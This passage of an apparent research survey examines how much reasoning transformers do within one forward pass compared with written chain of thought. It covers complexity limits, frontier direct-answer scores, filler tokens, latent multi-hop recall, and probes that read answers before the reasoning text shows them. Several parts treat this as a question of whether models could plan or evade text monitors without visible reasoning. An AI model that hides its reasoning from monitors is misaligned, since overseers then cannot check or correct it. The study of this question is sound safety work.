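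Tracking a series of rearrangements seems to exceed this limit. Suppose five cups stand in a row, and the network must work out their final order from a list of instructions for rearranging them. This means composing a list of permutations. The network can compute parity by counting the 1s and ignoring the order of the bits, but here the order of the instructions matters. For example, if three cups start in the order ABC, swapping the first two and then the last two gives BCA, while doing the swaps in the opposite order gives CAB.

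The five-object version of this task is a test case for a whole class of problems called NC¹. These are the problems that circuits can solve when their depth grows with the logarithm of the input length and each gate has at most two inputs. In 1986, David Barrington published a proof that any of these problems can be rewritten as a list of permutations of five objects. If a transformer with a fixed number of layers could handle lists of every length, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class. Most complexity theorists believe they are different, but nobody has proved it.

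The permutations in this task can be combined in pairs, like the bits in the parity tree, so 1,024 of them need only ten levels. Researchers often call the task inherently serial, but that is a little too strong. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) describes a network with log₂ k + 1 layers for a related task that combines k permutations from the input with k stored in the weights. Counting flattens the parity tree to a fixed depth, but nobody knows how to do the same for permutations.

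Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, tested small transformers on permutations of five elements. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly around 20 percent, the same as guessing one number out of five. To test whether written steps help only by giving the model more to learn from, they also trained models to output the partial results in parallel, without reading them back in. These models had the same information in training, but only the models that could read their own earlier results solved the task well. This suggests that the shallow networks needed more sequential computation, not just better supervision.

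The limit also applies to linear probes, which add only a little depth to the circuit. If no fixed-depth circuit can compose long lists of permutations, no linear probe can reliably read the result from a fixed-depth model's activations before the model starts to reason.

### What written steps add

Each pass can build on the tokens written before it, so a model can evaluate a circuit at one gate per token. Li and colleagues prove that a model with T written steps can evaluate any circuit with T gates. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much a transformer gains from different numbers of steps on an input of length n.

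| Written steps | Problems the model can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most those in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most those in L, which need only logarithmic memory |
| About n | Includes every finite-state machine, and so the five cups |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly those in P, which a computer can solve in polynomial time |

Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no concrete problem where a logarithmic number of chain-of-thought steps would help. Li and colleagues show that, under their assumptions about precision, that many steps add no computational power beyond TC⁰. A chain of ten binary tokens has only 1,024 possible contents, so a circuit can try all of them in parallel and keep the one that is consistent. For a chain of 100 binary tokens, it would have to try about 10³⁰. A wide enough network of fixed depth can in principle absorb a very short chain of thought, but this method quickly becomes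 impractical for longer ones.

The claims about what a single pass can't do depend on different assumptions, none of them proved.

| Problem | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Composing permutations of five objects | TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
| Deciding whether a path connects two points in an undirected graph | TC⁰ does not contain all of L |
| Working out the output of a given circuit | TC⁰ ≠ P |

*Let Me Think!* (2025) calls the assumption about graphs a common conjecture. Since P contains L, and L contains NC¹, the claim about permutations depends on the strongest of the three assumptions and the claim about circuits depends on the weakest. If TC⁰ equaled P, none of the three limits would hold.

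Li and colleagues also prove a limit that doesn't depend on this assumption. Real models use numbers of fixed precision, often 16 or 32 bits, and round after each operation. Under these conditions, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't compute parity on long enough inputs, because rounding eventually makes its count inexact. The one-layer parity network avoids this limit because it adds its bits exactly.

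### Three obstacles to internalization

These results separate three reasons why a model might fail to give an answer without reasoning.

| Obstacle | Example | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| No weights give the right answers in general | Long lists of permutations, if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ | More layers, repeated layers or written steps |
| The right weights exist, but training does not find them | Parity from answers alone | Intermediate results in training, or better-chosen examples |
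| The network can only store answers case by case | Short lists of permutations, if the network has too few layers to combine them | More memory, but only for stored cases |

Memorization quickly becomes impractical as lists get longer. Five objects have 120 possible orders, so a table needs 14,400 entries for lists of two permutations, 1.7 million for lists of three, and about 6 × 10²⁰ for lists of ten. A model may rely on such a table because it has too few layers to compute a general rule, or because it didn't learn the rule in training. Either way, it does well on questions from its training data and badly on new ones, as Pengmei and colleagues' direct-answer models did with unfamiliar entities.

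The difficulty with multiplication is mainly in training. Li and colleagues point out that multiplication lies in TC⁰, so the limit on shallow computation does not rule it out, which is consistent with the success of Bai and colleagues' two-layer network. The failure on 11-digit numbers is harder to classify, because a general method that fits into a fixed number of layers may still need more than 12. The failure to solve graph-colouring problems directly could come from any of the three obstacles.

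Training can also fail on short sequences that a shallow network can handle. Tsilivis and colleagues trained four-layer transformers to track a state over 15 to 25 inputs. Training on answers alone failed, while gradual removal often succeeded, in some cases even with one layer. Counters with a prime number of states were the hardest, and they offer a possible explanation. A network that counts modulo 12 can track the remainders modulo 3 and modulo 4 separately, which together determine the result. Counting modulo 11, or through the seven days of the week, can't be split this way, so the network needs one larger counter. They prove that the smaller counters need less width, but it is still a conjecture that this makes them easier to learn.

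*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) argues that the choice of training data determines whether a transformer learns a general algorithm for finding connections in a graph. It also cites studies in which language models were almost perfect on small graphs, but the task became harder for transformers to learn as the graphs grew. Adding layers would make sense only if depth were the limit, so researchers need to vary the training data and the number of layers separately to find out which is the obstacle.

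### Growing inputs and fixed questions

The limits on a single pass apply to inputs that can grow without end. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, explain that a transformer in the theory can read inputs of any length, whereas a real model has a fixed maximum, such as 256,000 tokens. For any finite set of questions, a shallow circuit can answer all of them, because it can contain a table with one gate to recognize each question. The theorem allows this table even if it is far too large to build. We therefore can't use the theorem to determine whether a particular model can answer a particular benchmark directly, or at what length a task becomes too hard. Merrill and Sabharwal likewise caution that transformers might easily solve the problems covered by their own result when the inputs are small.

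In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) asked how long an input a given number of layers can handle. The table shows sizes for which they prove that suitable weights exist. A regular language is a set of strings that a finite-state machine can recognize, so the first column covers tasks like the five cups.

| Layers | Regular languages | Connections in a graph |
|---|---|---|
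| 32 | Strings of up to 107 symbols | Up to 128 points |
| 80 | Strings of up to 440,000 symbols | Up to 2.1 billion points |

By these figures, four extra layers double the length of string a network can handle, and two extra layers double the size of graph. From the first row to the second, the strings become about 4,100 times longer with only 2.5 times as many layers. A model that wrote down the state after every symbol would need about 4,100 times as many steps. Adding width instead of layers is much less effective, because the width would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the input length.

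On tasks like these, a single model whose reasoning budget keeps growing is in the ceiling regime described earlier. It can answer directly only up to some problem length, while its written reasoning works on longer problems. A series of models could avoid this ceiling, because a modest number of extra layers in each successive model could keep pace with a large increase in written steps. However, this establishes only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. In Merrill and Sabharwal's experiments, the depth that transformers needed to learn hard regular languages closely matched the theory, which is encouraging. But on parity, training on answers alone can miss a solution that even a single layer can represent.

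A looped transformer gains depth without adding weights by running the same block of layers several times. If the number of repetitions grows with the logarithm of the input length, one set of weights can recognize a regular language or determine whether two nodes in a graph are connected, for inputs of any length. A million-token input then needs a constant multiple of about 20 repetitions, whereas writing down a state after every token would take a million steps.

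Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, compare this with blank padding tokens, which let a network do more work in parallel. With a fixed number of layers and polynomially many padding tokens, their idealized transformers solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. The scratch space in Huang and colleagues' network therefore can't replace depth. With padding and about (log n)^d repetitions, the transformers solve exactly the problems in TC^d, whose circuits are about (log n)^d deep. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) proves more generally that the depth of the equivalent circuit grows at most in proportion to the number of repetitions.

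Letting the number of repetitions grow as any fixed power of the logarithm of the input length gives the class NC, which contains the problems that parallel computers can solve very quickly. If NC and P differ, which is another unproved assumption, there are problems in P that none of these networks can solve, such as computing the output of a circuit whose gates depend on one another in a long chain. A model could solve that problem by writing one step per gate, but under this assumption no network could replace those steps with so few repetitions.

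## What frontier models answer without reasoning

Researchers have to test which questions a particular model can answer immediately, because limits that hold for inputs of every length don't determine this. Several groups have tested frontier models, the most capable models available at the time, by asking them questions, leaving no room for written reasoning and counting the correct answers.

### Arithmetic without working

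A model with its thinking mode switched off may still reason in its answer, as the Qwen3 models did. To prevent this, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, also showed each model ten solved problems that gave only the answers. Where the provider allowed it, they started the model's reply with "Answer:", so the next token had to belong to the answer. They tested 13 models on products of two four-digit numbers and on expressions that nest five to seven operations, such as ((8 + 5) × 3 − 9) × 2 + 4. A person would solve this one step by step, getting 13, 39, 30, 60 and finally 64.

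Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 45.8 percent of the nested expressions and 71.8 percent of the products right. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 23.2 and 33.2 percent, and the later GPT-5.5 got 99.8 and 98.5 percent. A model can do well on one task and poorly on the other. Qwen3.5-397B got 99.3 percent of the products right but only 18.9 percent of the expressions.

Baherwani and colleagues don't offer these scores as a ranking, because they reached the models through an online service and could not control how each provider ran them. When they ran Qwen3.5-397B themselves, it got 90.6 percent of the products right, almost nine points lower than through the service. OpenAI does not let users write the start of GPT-5.5's reply, so the model's near-perfect scores are weaker evidence of what it can do without reasoning. An eight-digit product is also usually several tokens long, and each token needs its own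 forward pass, so even a strictly direct answer usually takes more than one pass.

### Minutes of human work

A score on one set of problems reveals little about how far the direct-answer frontier extends, since the set may be too easy or too hard. METR, a research organization that measures what AI models can do, uses human time as its scale of difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, at which a model should succeed half the time. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on every task and fits a logistic curve to the results. Such a curve has the form

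p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b · log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a human takes in minutes, p(t) is the model's chance of success, and a and b are the fitted numbers. The chance is one half when log₂ t = a/b, so with a = 5 and b = 1 the horizon is 2⁵, or 32 minutes.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* applies the idea to direct answers from OpenAI's flagship model. It estimates a 50 percent horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The UK AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes on mathematics alone. *Think Fast*, an earlier study by the same team as the Astra paper, used data up to April 2026 to forecast that direct answers could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Even the lowest estimate for Astra is already above the 2028 figure. Astra did much better than earlier models on tasks that need several consecutive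 steps, such as following a chain of look-ups.

The estimate is rough because Astra solves nearly everything in the test suite. To cover longer tasks, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* assumes additional benchmarks whose problems would take people between 2 and 96 hours, so the fitted horizon depends partly on tasks the model never attempted. A commenter on the post argues that a horizon of 15 to 60 minutes is too short for a model to plan far ahead or evade good monitoring without writing anything down, but calls the trend extremely concerning.

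Models can handle much longer tasks when they reason. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 320 minutes on software tasks, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. The horizon is the task length at which the model has an even chance of success. Yet the same model gets fewer than half of the nested expressions right when it can't write out the steps.

The 320-minute figure and Astra's 30 minutes belong to different models, so their ratio does not show that reasoning lets a model take on tasks about eleven times as long. A lag compares two frontiers of the same system. Even for a single model, the ratio would not isolate what reasoning adds. METR's tasks are software jobs that an agent carries out over many turns, running code and reading the results, and a direct-answer test removes the tools and feedback along with the reasoning.

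The human times are not equivalent either. METR measured them for only 5 of its 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the others. METR originally defined a task's human time as the average time of the people who succeeded, so a puzzle that nine in ten people failed and the tenth solved in ten minutes would count as a ten-minute task. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) changed the definition to adjust for how many people failed.

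The pass mark matters just as much. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that an earlier version of METR's test gave Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50 percent but only 27 minutes at 80 percent. If both points lie on one logistic curve, each doubling of task length lowers the odds of success by only about a third. An error of five percentage points in the success rate then moves the 50 percent horizon by about 40 percent. The published ranges alone would allow a ratio from about 3 (170/60) to about 91 (729/8). A meaningful comparison would test one model on the same questions with and without reasoning, using the same human times and pass mark.

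### How many steps fit into a direct answer

Measuring a task by its number of steps avoids the problem of measuring it by how long people take. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) put a dictionary in the prompt that assigns a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. The model receives a list of these words and must return the sum of their numbers. If "apple" is 17, "chair" is −40 and "river" is 25, the answer is 2, and the task has three steps. The task requires no outside knowledge or planning. Sinha and colleagues looked for the longest list that each model could add up correctly at least 80 percent of the time.

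DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two very large open models, failed on lists of two words when they had to answer directly. DeepSeek-R1, which started from the same base model as V3 but reasons in writing, handled lists of about 200 words. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 words and GPT-5 more than 1,000.

A model that got 70 percent of two-word lists right would still fail at two steps, because the pass mark is 80 percent. Each step also combines three operations: finding the word's value, reading the current total and adding the two. Sinha and colleagues found that models were much better at any one of these alone. The numbers can be added in any order, so a fixed number of layers doesn't rule out the task the way it may rule out long lists of permutations. Sinha and colleagues say that their results describe existing pretrained models and might change with training on the task.

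They also give a simple formula for tasks that a model carries out one step at a time. If each step succeeds with probability p and the model never corrects a mistake, the longest task it completes with probability s has

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. At s = 0.8, a horizon of 200 steps requires 99.89 percent accuracy per step, and 1,000 steps require 99.98 percent. On these assumptions, less than a tenth of a percentage point per step separates R1 from GPT-5. The reasoning frontier, counted in steps, can therefore advance very quickly while accuracy on a single step hardly changes.

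In practice, accuracy does not stay constant. Sinha and colleagues also gave models one word per turn and had them write only the new total. Qwen3-32B always got the first turn right, but by turn 15 it had completed fewer than half of the tasks without a mistake. Models, including larger ones, were more likely to make errors after earlier errors in the conversation. When the Qwen3 models could think before each total, earlier errors no longer affected them. Without thinking, a written record of the intermediate results was therefore not enough to keep these models accurate. Taking a majority vote over several direct answers helped only slightly, which fits the earlier finding that repeated attempts are a poor substitute for a longer chain of thought.

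Newer models can apparently do well over two steps. If GPT-5.5's scores on nested expressions are genuine direct answers, it can do at least five consecutive operations at far above the 80 percent mark. Astra's gains on chains of look-ups also suggest that newer models can handle more steps. Neither result comes from Sinha and colleagues' test, so we can't place these models on the same scale.

### Filler tokens

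A model can sometimes answer better if the prompt contains filler tokens, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100, between the question and the answer. The filler contains no part of the solution, but the network runs each token through all its layers, and later positions can use the results. Like blank padding tokens, filler therefore adds parallel computation but no extra consecutive steps.

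*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) recounts that tests in 2023 found no benefit from replacing a chain of thought with dots. Later work showed that small networks could learn to use such filler, but only with special training. In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that recent frontier models benefit from filler without this training, and that repeating the question also helps. Baherwani and colleagues repeated the test using the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of their 13 models.

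| Model | Nested expressions | With filler | Four-digit products | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7 | 91.7 | 65.7 | 72.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2 | 26.2 | 33.2 | 30.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |

The best evidence comes from Opus 4.5, which gained 10 to 11 points on both tasks. The 30-point gain for Opus 4.6 is less reliable, because Anthropic does not let users insert text into that model's reply, and the responses that Baherwani and colleagues could score may be unrepresentative. They also note that filler helps much less than written reasoning on the same problems.

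Brauer and colleagues studied what happens at the filler positions in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. On small systems of equations, where the model has to solve for one variable to find the next, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31 to 61 percent and Kimi K2's from 18 to 36 percent. On questions that combine one fact with an addition, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93, DeepSeek V3 rose from 54 to 72 percent. Dots, numbers and letters helped about equally. Filler placed before the question had no effect, presumably because the model had not yet processed the question.

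The filler relays information from the question to the answer. Adding it cuts the share of attention that the position producing the answer directs to the question from as much as 15.8 percent to 3 or 4 percent. That position reads from the filler positions, which read from the question. In the equations task, intermediate values appear at the filler positions in the same order, from earlier to later layers, as they do in an ordinary direct answer. When the model writes out its reasoning, each value appears just before the model writes it. Filler thus seems to spread one pass over more positions, but not to replace a chain of thought.

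Brauer and colleagues tested whether the answer depends on what the network stores at the filler positions. They took pairs of questions with the same number to add but different facts, and copied the stored information from the first question's run into the second's. The first question's answer rose from about 96th to about 11th among the model's candidates for the second, and the model gave that answer outright in 13 percent of cases. The filler positions therefore carry some of the information the model uses, but usually not enough to determine its answer.

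Other results don't fit this account so well. When Baherwani and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B multiplication problems without solved examples, filler still helped after they blocked its positions from reading any earlier text. Those positions can't have been working on the question, so part of the benefit must come from elsewhere, perhaps from changes in attention or position. Some types of filler even hurt. Lists of animals or colours reduced Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on multiplication to almost zero because the model abandoned the short answer format. Gains from filler therefore don't directly measure extra computation.

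Training did not strengthen the effect. Baherwani and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to Qwen3-235B with many kinds of filler, and the model developed strong preferences among them. Its chance of finding the answer at least once in eight tries improved, but its success rate in a single try hardly did. Some models can write their own filler. Given examples and told not to reason in words, Kimi K2.5 did so in 71 percent of attempts, and its visible output was only counting. On those attempts, its accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7 to 45.8 percent with 25 numbers as filler.

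### Holding both facts without the answer

The question "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" requires two stored facts, that John Lennon performed the song and that he was married to Yoko Ono. Researchers call this a two-hop question and call Lennon the bridge entity, because he links the two facts but appears in neither the question nor the answer. If a model first writes "John Lennon", it can read the name back and look up his spouse in later passes. To answer directly, it must do both look-ups in one pass through its layers, so the layers that supply the second fact must come after those that produce the name.

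A correct answer does not prove that a model combined two facts. Many texts mention *Imagine* and Yoko Ono together, so the model may have learned the link directly. Similarly, a model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born may say "United States" because it has often seen her name near those words, or because that is a common answer. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, who give this example in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, therefore excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. Removing such shortcuts can lower performance by nearly a factor of three, according to *Opening the Black Box*, a survey by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) of research on reasoning inside language models.

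In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoided shortcuts by inventing facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 such sets of facts. For 450 sets, the training data also included the two-hop question, answered both directly and with a written intermediate step, so that the models could learn to combine facts. For the other 243, it included only the separate facts.

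On those 243, the models recalled each fact and did well on the two-hop questions when they could write the bridge entity first. When they had to answer directly, they did no better than chance. The order in which the layers store the facts can't be the whole explanation. If the network stored facts in random layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order, and accuracy should be near 50 percent. Balesni and colleagues forced the right order by training Llama's earlier layers on the first facts and its later layers on the second, but this did not help. A training signal that rewarded the network for representing the bridge entity partway through did not help either. The network learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

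The same kind of model succeeded under easier conditions. Llama 3 answered some two-hop questions directly when both facts had appeared together in one training document or in the prompt. It also answered some when only one of the facts was invented. For example, it learned that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala, and already knew from pretraining who created Scala. In this setup, it recalled over 99 percent of the new facts and about 65 percent of the old ones, but answered only about 20 percent of the two-hop questions. We would expect about 64 percent, roughly three times as many, if the model could always combine the facts it recalled.

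Balesni and colleagues hypothesize that the bridge entity has to play two incompatible roles. In training, the network learns to produce "Hay" as an output when it reads about Russ, and to start from "Hay" as an input when it looks up a birthplace. The internal form that suits an output may not work as an input. Writing the name down turns the output into an input. Another hypothesis is that networks represent facts from pretraining differently from facts learned in fine-tuning, but Balesni and colleagues point out that this would not explain why a model can combine one fact of each kind.

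Timing is another likely cause. Pan and colleagues describe work by Biran and colleagues, who found that the network often completes the first look-up too late for the second. Copying activations from a later layer back into an earlier one and letting the network continue corrected up to 66 percent of the wrong answers, because in those cases the model had the information it needed but too few layers left to use it.

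In addition problems, too, a model can have the facts without the answer. Brauer and colleagues asked models for sums such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon (74 + 6 = 80). When DeepSeek V3 got such a question wrong with filler in the prompt, both numbers could usually still be read from its activations, but their sum could not.

Models can learn to combine facts directly if they see enough examples. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2 networks from scratch on invented people linked by 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "teacher". A two-hop question might ask for the teacher of someone's instructor, and longer questions extend the chain. The researchers increased the number of training questions in large steps until the network got more than 80 percent of new questions right. The curriculum in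 the last column starts with two-hop questions and gradually adds longer ones. Its figures count only the questions of the full length.

| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions, no curriculum | With curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | – |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 40,000 |
| 4 | 16 million | 2 million | 100,000 |

Each additional hop multiplied the training data needed by ten, although the individual facts stayed the same and every network had seen all of them. The number of combinations matters more than the length of the chain. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions, the network learned four-hop questions from 20,000 examples. The curriculum reduced the data needed for four-hop questions twentyfold, but the requirement still grew with each hop. The trained network found the bridge entities in successive layers, so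 longer chains also used more layers. Yao and colleagues found similar data requirements in pretrained GPT-2 models and in versions with up to 770 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards.

The number of possible questions multiplies with each hop, which explains why training on more facts doesn't automatically produce the answers that follow from them. In Yao and colleagues' data, 20 facts about each person lead to 400 two-hop questions and 160,000 four-hop questions, and no ordinary collection of text would contain most of them. Frontier models have made some progress on longer chains. Brauer and colleagues report that in Greenblatt's later tests, Gemini 3 Pro answered 18 percent of three-hop questions directly and 34 percent with 300 filler tokens.

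### Distillation, size or data

Newer models answer harder questions without writing out their reasoning, but these tests don't show why. Training on written reasoning may have moved some of the steps into the weights. The networks may also be larger, or their training data may be better. Developers change several of these between releases, so comparing GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.5 can't separate their effects.

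Additional layers are probably not the main cause. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) measures opaque serial depth, which is roughly the longest path through a model's computation that doesn't pass through anything a person could read, such as a written token. Across open models, this depth closely follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. By definition, prompting, distillation and reinforcement learning don't change it. If closed models are similar, they have mostly learned to do more within about the same depth. Distillation could be one way they learned this, since it can teach a network to use its existing layers better.

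Better data could have the same effect without any distilled reasoning. Yao and colleagues trained a network on questions without written reasoning steps. It got 2 percent of four-hop questions right when trained on 20,000 questions, and all of them right when trained on 2 million, with no change in the network's size. The evidence that larger models help is weaker. Balesni and colleagues found that the gap between direct and reasoned answers to two-hop questions about real people and places may be narrowing as models grow, but larger models may have memorized more of the answers.

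DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 benefit from filler although neither had reinforcement learning on written reasoning, so such training isn't necessary for the effect. But V3 may have learned from the reasoning traces in its pretraining data, which makes it hard to distinguish better data from distilled reasoning.

A controlled test would train three copies of one base model, the first on questions with full reasoning traces, the second on the same questions with only the answers, and the third on an equal amount of unrelated text. All three would then directly answer new questions that take a known number of steps, with a strict limit on reply length. Repeating this with a larger base model would show how much size contributes. Wu and colleagues' experiment with Qwen3 made a similar comparison between traces and answers, but it allowed replies long enough to contain the reasoning.

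## Probing for the answer before and during reasoning

Testing a model's direct answers measures only what it outputs, but the network may have computed more. A probe can be used to look for the answer in the model's activations, either before the model writes anything or at any point while it reasons. For some questions, the answer the model will give is almost perfectly readable before it starts writing, while for others it becomes readable only as the model writes. Some of these studies use probes to predict the model's chance of success rather than its answer.

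### Four yes-or-no tasks

Cox and colleagues placed their probes at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", the last token before the reasoning starts. Their five models answered yes-or-no questions about whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from a short description, whether a social behaviour is acceptable and whether a statement about sport is plausible. The table gives the AUC of the best probe for each model and task. The last column shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the models reasoned in writing before answering.

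| Task | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gain from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.996 | 1.000 | +1.2 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 | 0.878 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.778 | +9.7 |
| Social behaviour | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.998 | −0.2 |
| Sport | 0.924 | 0.956 | 0.808 | 0.903 | 0.961 | +9.4 |

The AUC is above 0.9 on most tasks, the exception being logical deduction, where it ranges from 0.69 to 0.88. A typical logical deduction question describes three books on a shelf, with the blue one to the right of the orange one and the orange one to the right of the black one, and asks whether the black book is leftmost. The model has to combine two statements, and written reasoning helps most on this task. Cox and colleagues infer that the models work out these answers while writing.

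The pattern holds between tasks but not within logical deduction. Gemma 2 9B gained 24 points from reasoning, more than any other model, and its answers were the easiest to read in advance. Gemma 2 2B, whose answers were the hardest to read, was right about 62 percent of the time with or without reasoning. It sampled its responses with some randomness, so its answers may have been erratic. A low AUC can mean that a model has not worked out its answer yet, or that its final answer is partly noise.

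Cox and colleagues also took 50 correct responses for each model and task and replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations, the model changed its answer at most 20 percent of the time. The same was true of logical deduction, so the models could often give the same answer without the reasoning even where the probe predicted the answer poorly. On sport, by contrast, the probe's AUC for Gemma 2 9B was 0.956, but the model changed 52 percent of its answers without its reasoning. The worked examples in the prompt still contained full reasoning, so the ellipsis may have confused the model.

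A model can still change an answer that is readable early. When the researchers swapped in reasoning that pointed to the wrong answer, the models changed 52 to 78 percent of their answers about anachronisms, one of the two tasks with the most readable answers. Other models keep their answers despite such changes. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* reports that Gemma 2 9B got 99 percent of a set of true-or-false logic puzzles right, and on average became more confident in the correct answer when researchers corrupted a step of its reasoning.

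### Steering the answer

A probe could succeed by tracking something that merely accompanies the answer. To test whether their probes' directions influence what the models say, Cox and colleagues pushed the activations along them while the models wrote:

x̃_t = x_t + α · w

Here x_t is the list of activations at token t in the layer where the probe worked best, w is the probe's direction, and α sets the strength of the push. A positive α pushes towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". The researchers started with questions that a model had answered correctly and pushed it towards the opposite answer.

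Any large enough push can disrupt a network, so they also pushed the activations equally far in random directions at right angles to w. These pushes changed answers too, but the share of answers changed levelled off at around half, as we would expect from a model that was guessing. Pushing along the probe's direction changed more answers than the random pushes did in every combination. The difference was clearest in the two largest models, mainly because random pushes affected them less.

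Some steered responses are coherent. One model, steered towards "yes" on a question about Lionel Messi, claimed that he is a basketball player and reasoned correctly from there. Another noted that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then called the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible. Here, steering changed the answer but not the reasoning that was supposed to lead to it. Responses with only one of these errors are a minority, however. A language model judged that 108 of 200 randomly sampled steered responses contained both a false premise and a conclusion that did not follow.

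The steering test adds evidence that the direction affects the answer, which a high AUC alone can't show. In *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, Wang (2026) reviews research on where reasoning takes place and likewise treats probe results alone as suggestive, giving most weight to interventions that keep the amount of computation equal. However, Cox and colleagues kept steering until the model had finished its response, so they may have directly biased its choice of the final word. To test whether an early commitment carries through the reasoning, researchers would have to stop steering before the model states its answer.

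The results were weaker for GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason at length. Its answers were much harder to predict in advance on every task except anachronisms, where the AUC was still above 0.9. Even on that task, steering hardly changed its answers. Cox and colleagues, who tested only this one reasoning model, suggest that such models do more of the deciding in their chain of thought because their training rewards reasoning that leads to correct answers.

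### Following the answer through the reasoning

*Reasoning Theater*, by Siddharth Boppana, Annabel Ma and colleagues, tracks the answer through much longer reasoning in DeepSeek-R1 and the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS. The researchers cut off each chain of thought at successive points and tried to predict which of four options the model would finally choose. They used three methods:

- An attention probe reads the activations of all the tokens so far. It learns which tokens to weight most heavily, adds up their activations with those weights and predicts an answer from the total.
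- A forced answer comes from the model itself, after inserted text ends its reasoning and makes it name an option.
- A monitor, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads only the text so far and names the option that the reasoning favours, or says that it can't tell yet.

When the first two methods succeed well before the third, the model has an answer that it has not yet written down. This was common on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a broad exam benchmark that mostly tests recall. R1's answer could be predicted better than chance while the model was still processing the question. In 215 of 522 responses, the probe's confidence in one option started at 90 percent or higher and never fell below that level. On a question about the meaning of "New World Order", R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence in one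 of them hardly changed.

On GPQA-Diamond, the set of difficult science questions, all three methods improved gradually as the model reasoned. To compare the benchmarks, Boppana and colleagues measured how quickly each method's accuracy rose during the reasoning, then took the difference between the probe's slope and the monitor's. For example, if position in the reasoning runs from 0 to 1, and the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 0.6 to 1 while the monitor's rises from 0.2 to 1, the slopes are 0.4 and 0.8, and the gap is 0.4. For R1, the gap was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 on MMLU-Redux and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond, so it seems the probe could also detect that model's answers to the science questions somewhat earlier than the monitor could from the text.

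The slope gap compares how fast the methods improve and ignores where each begins, so part of the answer can be readable at the start even when the gap is near zero. The main text describes all three methods as starting near chance on GPQA-Diamond. But according to an appendix, the probe and the forced answer were both wrong about 40 percent of the time at the start of R1's reasoning. Two independent random guesses among four options would both be wrong about 56 percent of the time, so part of the answer was already available. The probes were also trained only on MMLU-Redux, which could make them worse on other questions. That can't explain the whole contrast, because the forced answers use no probe and gave R1 almost the same gaps (0.505 and 0.010).

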